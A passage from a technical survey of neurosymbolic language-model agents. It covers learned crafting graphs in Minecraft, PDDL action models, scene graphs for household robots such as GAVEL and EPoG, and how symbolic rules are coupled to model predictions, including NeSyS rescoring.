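The calculation is reliable only if the graph is accurate, and in a new environment nobody supplies a graph. XENON, an agent that Lee and colleagues first posted in May 2025 and revised in 2026, starts building one by asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open language model with 7 billion parameters. For each of 67 goal items, XENON asks what the item requires, and if the answer mentions a new item, it asks about that one too. A program discards any answer that would create a cycle, such as planks requiring sticks and sticks requiring planks.

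The resulting graph covered 75 items, and most of it was wrong. The model named the right ingredients for 23% of the items, and the right quantities as well for 8%. More than half of its answers included something unnecessary, and just as many left out something essential. Another 8% of the items didn't exist in the game, and 23% were unobtainable because they depended on an invented item. XENON started with both this graph and human-written plans for an iron sword, a golden sword and a diamond.

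The first time XENON crafts or smelts an item, it compares its inventory before and after, and replaces the guessed requirements with what it actually used. For mining, this comparison doesn't show which pickaxe was required, so XENON records the best one it owns at the time. This can overstate the requirement. For example, an agent that first mined coal while it owned an iron pickaxe would conclude that coal requires one. XENON lowers this risk by trying items with few requirements first.

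Failure is much less informative, because the agent learns only that a step did not work. When XENON decides that an item's requirements are wrong, it discards them and guesses that the item needs everything required by the three most similarly named items it has already obtained.

This works because a guessed recipe doesn't have to be correct, as long as it includes everything the item requires. For example, an iron nugget requires an iron ingot, but the language model guessed iron ore and a crafting table. The most similar items in the agent's records were the iron ingot, iron pickaxe and iron shovel, which together required a furnace, iron ore, coal, sticks, iron ingots and a crafting table. Most of that list is unnecessary for a nugget, but it includes the ingot. An agent that has collected everything on the list can craft the nugget, see that only the ingot was used up, and record the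 true recipe.

If the new guess fails too, XENON increases the required amount of each material. After more than three revisions, it treats the item as one that may not exist. It removes the item from the requirements of everything that depended on it, so that the agent can look for other ways to make those things. It also sets the item's requirements to eight of every material the agent has ever used for crafting, in case the item is real.

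### Was it the wrong action or the wrong ingredient?

A failed attempt to craft charcoal could mean that the agent lacked an ingredient or that it should have smelted the charcoal instead. XENON separates the two explanations by counting the successes S and failures F of each action (mine, craft and smelt) for each item. It rules out an action when F ≥ S + 2, so for an item it has never obtained, two failures are enough. The language model then chooses among the remaining actions. Once the agent finds an action that works, XENON reuses it without consulting the language model.

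When all three actions have failed twice, XENON treats the requirements as wrong, revises them, and resets the counts. This makes sense if the right action with the right ingredients usually works, but an agent that executes actions poorly can fail anyway, and XENON may then discard a correct recipe.

The method also slows down as the number of actions grows, because XENON has to rule out every action before it revises the recipe. In a text version of Minecraft, learning took about 1,400 steps with 3 actions and about 10,000 with 45. Increasing the number of goals from 67 to 120 raised the number of steps only to about 2,600.

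### Why not ask the language model to fix the graph?

Lee and colleagues showed the model its failed guess for the iron nugget together with the correct recipes of the three similar items, two of which contain iron ingots. The model repeated its wrong answer. It also repeated its wrong answer for charcoal, which was eight oak logs and no furnace.

They also measured the difference across all 67 goals in the text version of Minecraft, where a step always works if the action and the ingredients are right. The score is the share of items whose requirements in the learned graph exactly match those in the game.

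| Who corrects the requirements? | Who corrects the actions? | Items correct |
|---|---|---|
| XENON's algorithm | XENON's algorithm | 97% |
| XENON's algorithm | language model | 93% |
| XENON's algorithm | nobody | 84% |
| language model | XENON's algorithm | 57% |
| nobody | XENON's algorithm | 53% |
| nobody | nobody | 46% |

For actions, the language model did nearly as well as the algorithm. For requirements, asking it to correct itself was hardly better than leaving the errors in place. (When the team altered the game's rules, the language model's corrections to actions failed as well.)

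The comparison is slightly unfair to the language model because XENON's algorithm deliberately overestimates requirements, while the model was prompted for the item's requirements. A prompt for anything that might be useful could have worked better. The model was also small, so the result doesn't show that a frontier model would be as resistant to correction.

### A perfect recipe and a clumsy player

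In the full game, a separate controller carries out steps such as "mine 3 iron ore" and often fails. XENON learned about 60% of the requirements in 400 episodes with a controller that plays from images, and about 90% with hand-written control code. Self-correction by the language model reached about 40% with either controller, as did DECKARD, an earlier agent that never corrects its guessed graph.

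The team then measured how often agents obtained the goal items with the image-based controller. Optimus-1 and Optimus-2 are earlier Minecraft agents that received the correct graph.

| Agent | Language model | Graph | Overall | Iron items | Gold items | Redstone items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimus-2 | GPT-4V | supplied | 45% | 53% | 9% | 28% |
| Optimus-1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | supplied | 34% | 22% | 9% | 4% |
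| XENON | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | supplied | 79% | 83% | 73% | 75% |
| XENON | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | learned | 54% | 46% | 74% | 0% |

The last two rows show how much errors in the graph lower performance. The averages obscure how abrupt the effect is, because XENON tends to make a given item either almost always or almost never. With its learned graph, it made a bowl in 93% of attempts but never made a ladder. With the correct graph, it made the ladder in 95% of attempts. XENON never learned the redstone recipes, because the controller could not gather the large amounts of material that XENON requires after repeated failures.

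Optimus-1 had the correct graph and the same language model as XENON but did much worse. It puts the list of required items into the prompt and has the model write the whole plan at once. In 44% of its failed episodes, the plan left out an item that was on the list. XENON's program goes through the list itself and asks the language model for only one action at a time, which eliminated this error. So a good part of the benefit comes from having a program follow the graph.

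These success rates apply to a version of the game that places ore near the player. In the standard game, XENON with the correct graph obtained iron items 24% of the time and never obtained gold or diamond items. A planner that always produced a correct plan did hardly better, with 27% for iron and zero for gold and diamond. The problem in the standard game is finding the ore, which a graph of recipes can't help with.

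### Language models that write whole action models

A list of ingredients is enough to plan crafting, but planning in a kitchen or a warehouse requires each action's preconditions and the facts it adds and deletes. In 2023, Guan and colleagues proposed having a language model write these in PDDL and a conventional planner do the planning. People still had to correct errors in the PDDL.

Later work used feedback from the environment instead of from people. *Language Models can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* (2024) introduced PSALM, which starts with the names of the actions and the vocabulary of possible facts, but no preconditions or effects. PSALM tries out sequences of actions and has a language model infer preconditions and effects from what happened. It then assembles a PDDL file from these inferences and checks whether a planner can solve the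 task with it. If not, PSALM repeats the process. *PSALM-V* (2025) extends this to robots and other visual settings, where the agent also has to extract the initial facts from images.

*Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models write action models from a description alone, using 101 planning domains. Each description explains the available facts and actions in ordinary language but leaves out the preconditions and effects, which the model has to infer. A program checks whether the resulting PDDL file is valid, then compares its contents with a reference file. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) later raised the scores with a team of language-model agents. One searches the web for missing background knowledge, one writes the file, and two test it, partly by writing new tests aimed at the errors they see. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

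| Language model | Method | Valid files | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | three rounds of syntax correction | 75.2% | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | three rounds of syntax correction | 89.1% | 65.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | three rounds of syntax correction | 78.2% | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Agent2World | 93.1% | 63.7 | 68.2 |

Invalid files apparently count as zero in the F1 scores, so the scores understate how accurate the valid files are. Dividing by the share of valid files gives DeepSeek-R1 a precondition score of about 73. By the same calculation, Agent2World raised the precondition score within valid files only from about 63 to 68, so most of its gain came from producing more valid files.

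The most common errors of meaning were missing preconditions and effects. Language models were also poor at finding such errors. When people and a language model both checked files written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for mistakes, their judgements agreed barely more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.10, where 1 is full agreement).

Comparing a file with a reference also has a weakness, since two different files can describe the same kitchen equally well. Laule and colleagues therefore judge a file by whether its plans work. Their August 2026 benchmark gives the language model a looser description, without the vocabulary of facts, and runs the finished plan in a simulator hidden from the model. Their own system, PDDLCoder, edits its files using a syntax checker and a planner. A second language model checks the resulting plan for steps that make no sense, such as pulling a ring off a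 peg while another ring sits on top of it.

With DeepSeek v4 Flash, PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of 106 problems, while the better of two earlier PDDL generators solved 45.3%. The same language model solved 74.5% when it reasoned step by step and wrote the plan itself, so using a poorly written action model was worse than using none. Direct planning even did slightly better than PDDLCoder on the ring puzzle, and it used about a twentieth of the tokens, so writing a formal model hardly seems worth the effort for short tasks. But direct planning solved no problem with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest one in the test.

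The critic that reads the plans was the most valuable of PDDLCoder's checks. Without it, success fell to 68.9% overall and from 93% to 40% on the ring puzzle. A planner can prove that a plan follows from the file, but it cannot detect that the file leaves out the upper ring. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) treats repair as a search through possible versions of the file, guided by sample plans and by landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point.

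### Graphs for memory and for diagnosis

Some agents use similar-looking graphs as memory. AriGraph, a 2024 memory system for agents in text games, stores observations as links such as "key, is in, chest" and connects each one to the moment the agent made it. The agent can then look up where it saw the key. AriGraph has no formal preconditions or effects, so a planner can't use it to compute what turning the key will do.

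*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, October 2026) deals with knowledge that is scattered across old records. An agent must use the maintenance logs of a simulated factory to find and repair a hidden fault. One log may link a stoppage at machine B to a failure at machine A, and another may link a stoppage at C to a failure at B. A language model turns these logs into an ontology, a set of statements about types of things and how they relate, such as suppliers and recipients. The agent can then suspect A when C stops. A program marks each suspicion as confirmed, refuted or still open, depending on what the agent has observed. Unlike an action model, which predicts what will happen next, this ontology mainly helps to explain what has already gone wrong and to block repairs that the evidence doesn't support.

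In the largest factories, OntoAct repaired 90% of the faults, compared with 65% for an agent that writes its rules in natural language and 37.5% for WALL-E. NeSyC, a 2025 agent that learns logical conditions for its actions and checks each proposal against them, used up its turns without making any repairs, right or wrong. The OntoAct team adapted the rival agents to a task they were not designed for, so the exact gaps mean little. But NeSyC also did badly in some runs in Mars, where the team inspected what it had learned and found conditions so strict that the agent kept waiting instead of acting. XENON's inflated ingredient lists are also far too strict, but they cause less trouble because XENON still tries to gather everything on the list, and the first success replaces the list with the true recipe.

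## What does a scene graph add?

An agent with a complete graph of recipes still has to find the ore. A scene graph helps by recording where particular objects are, and a program updates it as the agent looks around and acts.

### This cup and cups in general

*Integrated Exploration and Sequential Manipulation on Scene Graph with LLM-based Situated Replanning* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) defines a scene graph as G = (V, E, A). V is a set of nodes, one for each thing in the scene. Each node has an identifier such as "cup 2", a label such as "cup", a geometric shape and a box marking the space the object occupies. E is a set of directed edges from each supporting object to whatever it holds. Each edge is labelled "on" or "contain" and gives the relative position of the two objects. A is a set of attributes, such as whether an object can support others and whether a container is open.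 The edges form a tree in which a house contains rooms, rooms contain furniture and appliances, and these hold smaller objects.

A scene graph describes particular objects in one place at one time. The link "table 1, on, cup 2", for example, holds in only one kitchen, and only until someone picks up the cup. *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2026) rightly lists scene graphs separately from knowledge graphs, although this link would also fit its description of knowledge graphs as triples of an entity, a relation and another entity. An agent told to wash the cup needs the knowledge graph to work out that it should use the dishwasher and the scene graph to find the cup.

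### Adding links is easier than deleting them

*WALL-E 2.0* builds its scene graph with a single formula:

Gₜ = f(oₜ) ∪ Gₜ₋₁

Here oₜ is the agent's observation at step t, and f turns it into a small graph of what the agent can see at that moment. The program adds this graph to everything recorded so far, so the agent still has a list of what is in the fridge after walking away.

A literal union never deletes anything. If the agent moves lettuce 1 from the sink to the fridge, the new observation adds a link to the fridge, but the old link to the sink stays. The graph then shows the lettuce in two places, like the PDDL agent whose "move" action lacks a deletion.

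The code printed in *WALL-E 2.0* suggests that the implementation does more than the formula. For ALFWorld, it stores the graph as a table of locations, each with a list of items or the word "Unexplored". One rule checks this table whenever the agent has empty hands and proposes to go somewhere. The rule rejects the trip if the agent has already explored that location and the object it needs isn't there. It suggests a location where the table lists the object or, if there is none, the unexplored locations.

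The program must remove at least the word "Unexplored" from the table, because otherwise this rule could never reject a trip. It is unclear whether the program also removes items, because the printed functions only read the table, and the demo that the team released with *WALL-E* in 2024 predates the scene graph. If each new look at a location replaces its whole list, the lettuce would stay listed in the sink only until the agent looked there again. Until then, the rule could send an agent that needs the lettuce back to the sink, because it suggests the first matching location in the table.

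*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system for real robots that explicitly deletes links from its scene graph. After the robot tries to pick up a cup, a vision-language model (a language model that also processes images) judges from the camera images whether the attempt succeeded. If the model judges that it did, the program records that the robot is holding the cup and deletes the link between the cup and its previous location. Each node also has a confidence value and the time when the robot last saw the object, so the program can distinguish old records from recent ones.

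People also move cups, and then no action by the robot triggers the deletion. The robot can conclude that a cup is gone only if its camera would have shown the cup had it still been there. Yang and colleagues assume that a robot entering a room sees everything outside closed containers, so if it sees no cup on the table, the cup isn't there. Real views are often blocked, so in Thea a missing record is only a reason to look again or to open a likely cupboard.

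### Checking a plan or deriving it

SayPlan, a 2023 system for mobile robots in large buildings, used a scene graph to check a language model's plans. The language model first received a collapsed graph without the details of each room, and expanded the rooms that seemed relevant to the task. It then wrote a plan, which a simulator ran on the graph. If a step was impossible, such as putting a coffee mug where it could not go, the simulator returned an error message and the language model tried again. However, each correction required another call to the language model, even when the fix was obvious, and the new plan could contain new mistakes.

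Yang and colleagues' system, EPoG, derives the plan from the graph instead. A program compares the current scene graph with a graph of the goal and finds the minimal set of edits that turns one into the other. Each edit corresponds to a robot action. For example, deleting the edge between the counter and the apple means picking up the apple, and inserting an edge between the plate and the apple means placing it there. Changing a container's attribute means opening or closing it. The program then searches for the order of actions with the shortest travel distance in which the robot picks up each object before putting it down.

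The language model has two smaller jobs. It guesses which room and which piece of furniture an unseen object might be in or on, and the program adds this guess to the graph as if it were a fact. If the object isn't there when the robot arrives, the program replaces the guess with a new one and plans again. The language model also suggests what to do when a movement is impossible, for example because a cup blocks the way to a tissue box.

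In 46 simulated homes, EPoG completed 91.3% of its tasks, which involved carrying several objects to where they belonged. A language model that planned alone, with up to 20 retries, completed 17.4%. A third system explored the whole home first, then used a graph planner with hand-written rules for blocked movements. It completed every task, but EPoG travelled about 36% less. All four of EPoG's failures happened because its language model mishandled several obstacles at once, so the hand-written rules were more reliable, although a person had to write them.

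These edits can only move things and open or close them. None of them can mark a plate as washed, and comparing a dirty plate with a clean one doesn't reveal that the robot should run the dishwasher.

### How GAVEL repairs a plan

*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model to make the plan and the scene graph to predict the plan's effects. The language model can work out, for example, that washing a plate involves a dishwasher. The graph contains rooms, objects and the robot, and its edges include "inside", "on top", "near" and "holding". The graph also records whether an object is open, switched on, cooked, washed or dried.

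The robot has nine actions: navigating, grasping, releasing, placing something on top of or inside something else, opening, closing, and switching on or off. Each has preconditions and effects, which together define the transition function

f(G, a) = eff_a(G) if pre_a(G) holds, and ⊥ otherwise.

Here G is the current graph, a is the action, and ⊥ marks an impossible action. There are four kinds of precondition:

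- Proximity: the robot must be near the object.
- Affordance: the object must allow the action, as a fridge allows opening and a plate does not.
- Gripper state: the gripper must be empty for grasping, or hold the object that the robot wants to place.
- Accessibility: any container around the object must be open.

When a step fails because a precondition is unmet, that precondition often determines which steps are missing. Suppose the instruction is to move the potato from the fridge to the counter, and the language model writes only two steps, "grasp the potato" and "place it on the counter". The program runs the plan on the scene graph, stops at the first unmet precondition, inserts the steps needed to meet it and runs the plan again.

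| Problem | Steps the program adds |
|---|---|
| The potato is inside a closed fridge | go to the fridge, open it |
| The robot is too far from the counter | go to the counter |
| The fridge is still open at the end | go to the fridge, close it |

The two steps have become seven without another call to the language model. The last problem violates a separate safety requirement rather than a precondition. The robot must close whatever it opened and switch off dangerous appliances.

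The action definitions don't provide a fix for every failure. Presumably they can't fix a plan for washing a plate that never uses the dishwasher, because every step may be possible and the plate still ends up dirty. When there is no such fix, the program describes the problem to the language model, which can write up to five plans in total. The program also records the versions it has tried, so it can't alternate forever between two repairs that undo each other.

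### Guessing where the mug is

For each object the robot hasn't seen yet, GAVEL tracks the probability that each reachable room contains it. The initial probabilities come from a small neural network that the team trained on 11,218 object placements in simulated homes. The network scores types of room, so if a home has two bedrooms, each gets half of the bedroom score. When the robot finds the object in a room, that room's probability becomes 1. If the robot searches a room without finding the object, the program removes that room and scales up the other probabilities.

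There are other ways to get the initial guesses. EPoG asks a language model each time. Mahdi, Cassinelli and colleagues (2026) use a language model to generate such knowledge in advance and train small models on it, so that a robot can use the knowledge in real time (*Relational Semantic Reasoning on 3D Scene Graphs*).

GAVEL uses its beliefs to decide which of several tasks to do first. It assumes that the robot will search the rooms r₁, r₂, … in order of decreasing probability. If the object turns up in the k-th room, the search costs

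κₖ = D(x, r₁) + Σₘ₍ₘ﹤ₖ₎ [s(rₘ) + D(rₘ, rₘ₊₁)] + η s(rₖ).

D is the walking distance between two places, x is the robot's current position, and s(r) is the distance it covers in searching all of room r. The last room counts only in part because the robot stops when it sees the object, and η is the expected fraction of that room searched by then. The expected distance is the average of the κₖ, weighted by the probabilities.

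Say the robot needs a mug, and η is one half. The numbers here are invented.

| Room | Probability | Walk from the previous place | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.5 | 4 m | 10 m |
| Living room | 0.3 | 5 m | 15 m |
| Bedroom | 0.2 | 6 m | 10 m |

- Found in the kitchen: 4 + 5 = 9 m
- Found in the living room: 4 + 10 + 5 + 7.5 = 26.5 m
- Found in the bedroom: 4 + 10 + 5 + 15 + 6 + 5 = 45 m

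The expected travel distance is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 26.5 + 0.2 × 45 = 21.45 m. A robot that assumed the mug was in the kitchen would expect to travel 9 m and might put the mug ahead of a task 15 m away, although that task requires a shorter trip on average. Suppose the robot does another task first, passes through the whole kitchen and sees no mug. The probability that the mug is in the living room rises to 0.6, and the probability that it is in the bedroom rises to 0.4. From the kitchen, the expected travel distance is 0.6 × 12.5 + 0.4 × 31 = 19.9 m.

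In GAVEL's tests, the most likely room was the right one in only 47% of 832 queries about homes that the network had not trained on, so treating that room as certain would often be a mistake. The assumed search order is cruder than the belief itself, though, because the robot would search a large, distant room with a probability of 0.30 before a small one next door with 0.29.

With at most five tasks, the program can compare every possible order. It picks the most efficient order in which the tasks don't interfere with each other. The robot does only the first task, then the program updates the beliefs and chooses again. This applies the idea of model-predictive control to whole tasks instead of single actions.

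### Results on household tasks

The team tested GAVEL on tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of simulated household activities. One test had 100 long single tasks, which took about 12 actions each in the reference solutions. The other had 500 instructions that each combined two to five shorter tasks and left some objects' locations unknown. The table gives the results with Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter language model. The versions of SayPlan and EPoG recreate the main mechanisms of those systems within GAVEL's software.

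| Method | Single tasks | Combined tasks | Distance, combined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 41.2% | 19.9% | 86.7 m |
| Errors go back to the language model (SayPlan) | 76.4% | 75.6% | 83.0 m |
| Graph edits produce the plan (EPoG) | – | 60.2% | 84.5 m |
| Graph repairs, one call to the language model | 76.2% | – | – |
| GAVEL | 91.8% | 92.6% | 78.0 m |

On single tasks, repairing plans and returning error messages worked equally well on their own, but repairs needed one call to the language model, while error messages needed an average of 2.7. Together they solved many more tasks than either did alone, with an average of 1.5 calls. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, repairs worked clearly better than error messages (67.7% against 55.4%), which makes sense because a weak model is worse at using error messages to fix its plan. The full system raised that model's score from 21.8%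 to 88.8%.

The EPoG version solved all 301 instructions that required only moving objects, where it did better than GAVEL, but failed all 199 that required something to be cooked, washed or dried. A language model's benefits therefore outweigh its mistakes only when the goal requires more than moving objects.

Wang and colleagues report a modest reduction in travel, about 5.4% compared with a "static variant" that commits to the most likely room for each object and fixes the order of tasks at the start. Keeping the whole belief but still fixing the order reduced the distance from 82.5 m to 79.7 m. Choosing again after each task reduced it to 78.0 m, so reordering by itself saved only about 2%. A robot that knew where everything was would have needed 56.2 m. The full method therefore closed about a sixth of the gap between the static variant and that robot, and most of the remaining gap is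 probably due to having to search at all.

GAVEL also helped much larger language models. This table covers 100 of the 500 combined instructions.

| Language model | Alone | With GAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.6% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.6% | 99.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol alone did hardly better than a model with 8 billion parameters, which is odd and suggests that most of these failures had little to do with hard reasoning. The planning times also suggest this. GAVEL added at most 0.2 seconds to the average for the two large models, while a single call took more than 15 seconds, so almost all their plans must have needed only mechanical repairs, such as adding a forgotten step to walk somewhere or close a door.

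The comparison also makes the large models look weaker than they would be in practice. "Alone" means that the model wrote one plan and a program executed it without returning any feedback. Returning error messages had raised Qwen3-8B from 19.9% to 75.6%, and a stronger model would probably make better use of them. Wang and colleagues did not report that test for the large models, so it is unclear how much the repairs would add to a large model that receives error messages.

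### What GAVEL gets in advance

GAVEL starts with knowledge that a robot in an unfamiliar home would lack. It has the floor plan, including which rooms connect, and correct definitions of all nine actions, whereas WALL-E and XENON have to learn what their environments require. Two small language models, fine-tuned on 8,000 artificial examples, extract the relevant objects and the goal from each instruction. Every method in the comparison used these two models, so they don't explain GAVEL's lead, but they do affect its absolute scores.

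They were also its weakest part. Of 38 remaining failures on the combined tasks, 21 came from errors in extracting the objects, 9 from goals that the plan didn't reach, and only 5 from plans that the robot couldn't execute. The graph doesn't protect against a misunderstood instruction. If the extractor misses a plate, the program checks the plan against a goal without that plate, and the plan passes.

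The tests were also symbolic. A grasp succeeded whenever its preconditions held, and the graph contained nothing about whether the arm could reach the shelf without hitting a bottle. The team also ran the 100 single tasks in BEHAVIOR-1K's full simulator and got the same outcomes as in its own faster one, but this only confirms that both simulators apply the symbolic rules in the same way.

### Errors from the camera

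EPoG and GAVEL both assume accurate observations, so their success rates don't reflect perception errors. A real robot has to build its graph from images, and its planner will treat any errors in that graph as true.

*Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (Dinesh and Park, 2025) describes a system that adds objects to a scene graph for a robot arm at a table. To add an apple, the system first asks a vision-language model whether the image contains one, because the model may make up a position if asked for it directly. If the answer is yes, the model draws a box around the apple in the image. The system combines this box with depth measurements from several viewpoints, removes the tabletop, and groups the remaining points into objects. The centre of the group that matches the box becomes the apple's position in the graph.

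The graph updates were correct in all ten experiments, most of which had only five trials, but the robot's task success rate ranged from 20% to 100%. The rate was lowest when the robot was asked to move "the lone isolated fruit" near the other fruits. The vision-language model often chose the wrong spot, and the graph could still correctly record where the fruit ended up. With a clearer request, the robot succeeded every time. In the most cluttered experiment, where it first had to take the lid off a toolbox, it succeeded 60% of the time, and vision errors contributed to the failures. People had prepared the starting graphs by hand for this and several other experiments, so the perfect score applies to updating a graph, not to building one from scratch.

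Errors can also arise after an action, when the system misjudges what the robot has just done. Thea's evaluation tested this at 90 moments on three kinds of robot, with 30 moments after a success, 30 after a failure and 30 while the action was still under way. The vision-language model that judges the outcomes was right 93.3% of the time. It classified every success correctly, but it also classified two of the failures (6.7%) and four of the unfinished actions (13.3%) as successes. With so few moments of each kind, the true error rates could easily be half or twice as high.

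False verdicts of success are the harmful mistakes, because Thea's program can edit the graph only after a verdict of success. If the gripper misses a cup but the verdict is "success", the graph shows the robot holding the cup, and the robot sets off to deliver it.

Even an imperfect judge is far better than none. The developers calculate that a robot whose actions each work 80% of the time completes a five-step task 33% of the time if it never checks, and 91% of the time if it checks and makes up to five attempts at each step. But false records accumulate over a long day. At the same 80% success rate, a fifth of attempts fail, and if the judge marks 6.7% of those failures as successes, about 1.3% of attempts put a false fact into the graph. Over 50 attempts, the chance of recording at least one false fact is about 50%. The robot can still correct the record when its camera next shows the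 cup on the table, but only if it has a reason to look there.

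## How should the symbolic part act on the language model?

To make a rule affect what the language model does, a program can show the model the rule, check the model's proposals against it, use it to rescore the model's predictions, or prevent the model from writing anything that breaks it. Rescoring and prevention work even if the model can't interpret the rule, but they also make it harder for the model to compensate when the rule is wrong.

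### A wineglass and a closed dishwasher

Suppose an agent holding a wineglass stands at a closed dishwasher, and its language model is about to select the action of putting the glass in. The rule is that an object can only go into an open container.

If the rule is in the prompt, the model reads it along with its instructions and, ideally, opens the dishwasher first. With a check, the model proposes putting the glass in, and a program returns an error saying that this will fail because the dishwasher is closed. Reranking applies to predicted outcomes rather than proposed actions. The model assigns a probability to each of several outcomes, and the program lowers the score of "the glass is in the dishwasher" and raises the score of "nothing happens". Constrained decoding limits what the model can write as it generates text, so while the dishwasher is closed, the model can write "open dishwasher"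 but not "put wineglass in dishwasher".

| Coupling | If the language model ignores the rule | If the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | The agent tries to put the glass in and fails. | The model may follow the rule or rely on its own knowledge. |
| Check with feedback | The model can propose the same action again. | The program rejects a good action, and the agent wastes attempts or gives up. |
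| Reranking | It can't, because the program changes the scores afterwards. | A correct prediction loses points, but other rules or the model's own confidence can still save it. |
| Constrained decoding | It can't, because the program blocks the action. | The agent can never choose the blocked action, so it never finds out that the action works. |

Real systems mix these approaches. WALL-E returns feedback and also overrides the model's prediction, and GAVEL's program repairs many plans itself before it returns an error.

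### Rules and verdicts as text

Rules written in ordinary sentences work badly when they contradict what a model has learned. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Code over Words* with Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing word blocks, so that lava can become safe or the player can become a wall. In 45 situations, they compared the probability of a move that followed from the current rules with that of a move that followed from the words' usual meanings. With the rules in ordinary sentences, the first probability minus the second was −0.18 for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, so the move based on the usual meanings was more likely. The 8-billion version showed less of this bias. Writing the rules as code raised the larger model's difference to +0.29.

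In that test, the model read the code but no computer ran it, so the format of a rule matters even within a prompt. The test used Llama 3, a model from 2024, and measured its immediate next word, without any reasoning beforehand. *WALL-E 2.0* attributes part of its lead over an agent with natural-language rules to the same problem.

To follow a written rule, a model also has to keep track of the state. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four language models prose descriptions of what each action requires, and a program checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. When the models wrote complete plans in advance, the best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When they acted step by step, the best one solved only 40%. An agent could have matched the higher score by writing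 a whole plan first and then executing it, so the environment does not explain the lower score. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most of their failed attempts ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold.

A check removes this burden because the program tracks the state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite earlier findings that plans get worse when language models criticise their own work and better when a sound external checker does it. But the model still has to act on the checker's reply. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) recorded what models did after a household simulator rejected an action. A 4-billion-parameter model immediately repeated the rejected action 74.5% of the time, and a 27-billion-parameter model did so 8.3% of the time. The error message was vague, stating only that the action was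 invalid or the object unreachable. More specific messages helped considerably in the tests of GAVEL.

### How NeSyS rescores predictions

NeSyS, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in February 2026 and later revised, doesn't require the model to read any rules. The language model assigns a probability pᵢ to each candidate for the next state. Each rule is a Python function that scores every candidate, normally between −1 (wrong) and +1 (right), and returns 0 when it doesn't apply. The program multiplies each rule's score eᵢⱼ by a learned weight wⱼ and adds up the results:

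Eᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ eᵢⱼ

It then chooses the candidate with the highest value of

pᵢ × exp(γEᵢ), where γ = 1 + max(log p) − min(log p).

The factor γ sets how strongly the rules count. It grows with the gap between the most and least likely candidates, so the rules become stronger when the language model is more confident. Here is the wineglass again, with invented numbers:

| Predicted outcome | p | E | Result with γ = 1 | Result with adaptive γ |
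|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glass is in the dishwasher | 0.98 | −1 | 0.36 | 0.002 |
| Nothing happens | 0.015 | +1 | 0.04 | 7.99 |
| The glass breaks | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With γ = 1, the wrong outcome still ranks first because the model's confidence outweighs the rules. The adaptive value, 1 + (−0.02) − (−5.30) = 6.28, ranks "nothing happens" first. The results no longer add up to 1, but only their order matters.

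In practice this penalty works almost like a hard constraint, although Zhao and colleagues call it soft because no candidate's probability ever becomes exactly zero. One candidate beats another if its lead in E, multiplied by γ, exceeds the difference between their log-probabilities. That difference can never be larger than the gap, and γ is always the gap plus 1, so a lead of one point in E wins however confident the language model is. In the example, a lead of 0.67 would have been enough. The language model's probabilities determine the choice only when the rules don't apply or nearly cancel out. This may be why a version that discarded every candidate with a poor rule score did about as well as the standard formula.

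As a side effect, the formula can strengthen the rules even when nothing about the glass has changed. If the list also contained an absurd outcome with a probability of one in a million, γ would rise to about 14.8, and a lead of 0.28 would be enough for "nothing happens" to win.

Adding up scores helps the system tolerate flawed rules. One rule for PlanCraft, a crafting environment based on Minecraft, slightly rewards any prediction in which the crafted item changes, even when it shouldn't. Other rules penalise such predictions, so the total can still be right. On the PlanCraft questions used for development, active rules favoured the right answer in roughly a quarter of cases and a wrong answer in 14%, and made no difference in the rest. In WALL-E, by contrast, a single false alarm is enough to change a prediction from success to failure.

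### Each part learns from the other's errors

NeSyS starts with an untrained set of rules and a language model that has not yet seen the environment. The language model answers the development questions, and a program groups its mistakes by similarity. For each group, GPT-5-mini writes a rule meant to correct the mistakes. The system keeps the rule only if it raises overall accuracy on the development questions. If it doesn't, GPT-5-mini can try up to three times to improve it. Unlike a WALL-E rule, a NeSyS rule can therefore make some correct predictions wrong, as long as it corrects a larger number of wrong ones.

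The rules then determine which transitions the language model trains on. For each recorded transition, the program counts the rules, k, that give the true outcome a nonzero score. It keeps every transition with k = 0 and samples the others with a probability proportional to 1/k, so a transition covered by four rules is a quarter as likely to be included as one covered by a single rule. This shifts the training data towards transitions that few or no rules cover. The count is crude, because a rule that wrongly penalises the true outcome also counts as covering it.

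Fine-tuning changes which mistakes the language model makes. The system then removes rules that have become harmful, groups the remaining mistakes and writes new rules for them. This second round can reveal errors that more serious ones had hidden. On WebShop questions about the layout of product pages, the rules for Qwen3-4B scored 23.5% on their own before the model was fine-tuned and 100% afterwards.

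Across the environments, the language models trained on 35% to 60% of the available transitions. In one PlanCraft run, this cut training time on four GPUs from 2.3 hours to 0.8, and the calls to GPT-5-mini cost less than a dollar. Language models trained on randomly selected transitions were about as good on their own, but worse when combined with the rules.

### Results in three environments

Zhao and colleagues tested NeSyS on PlanCraft, ScienceWorld and WebShop, mostly with multiple-choice questions about the next state. The table gives mean accuracy over the three environments for two small language models.

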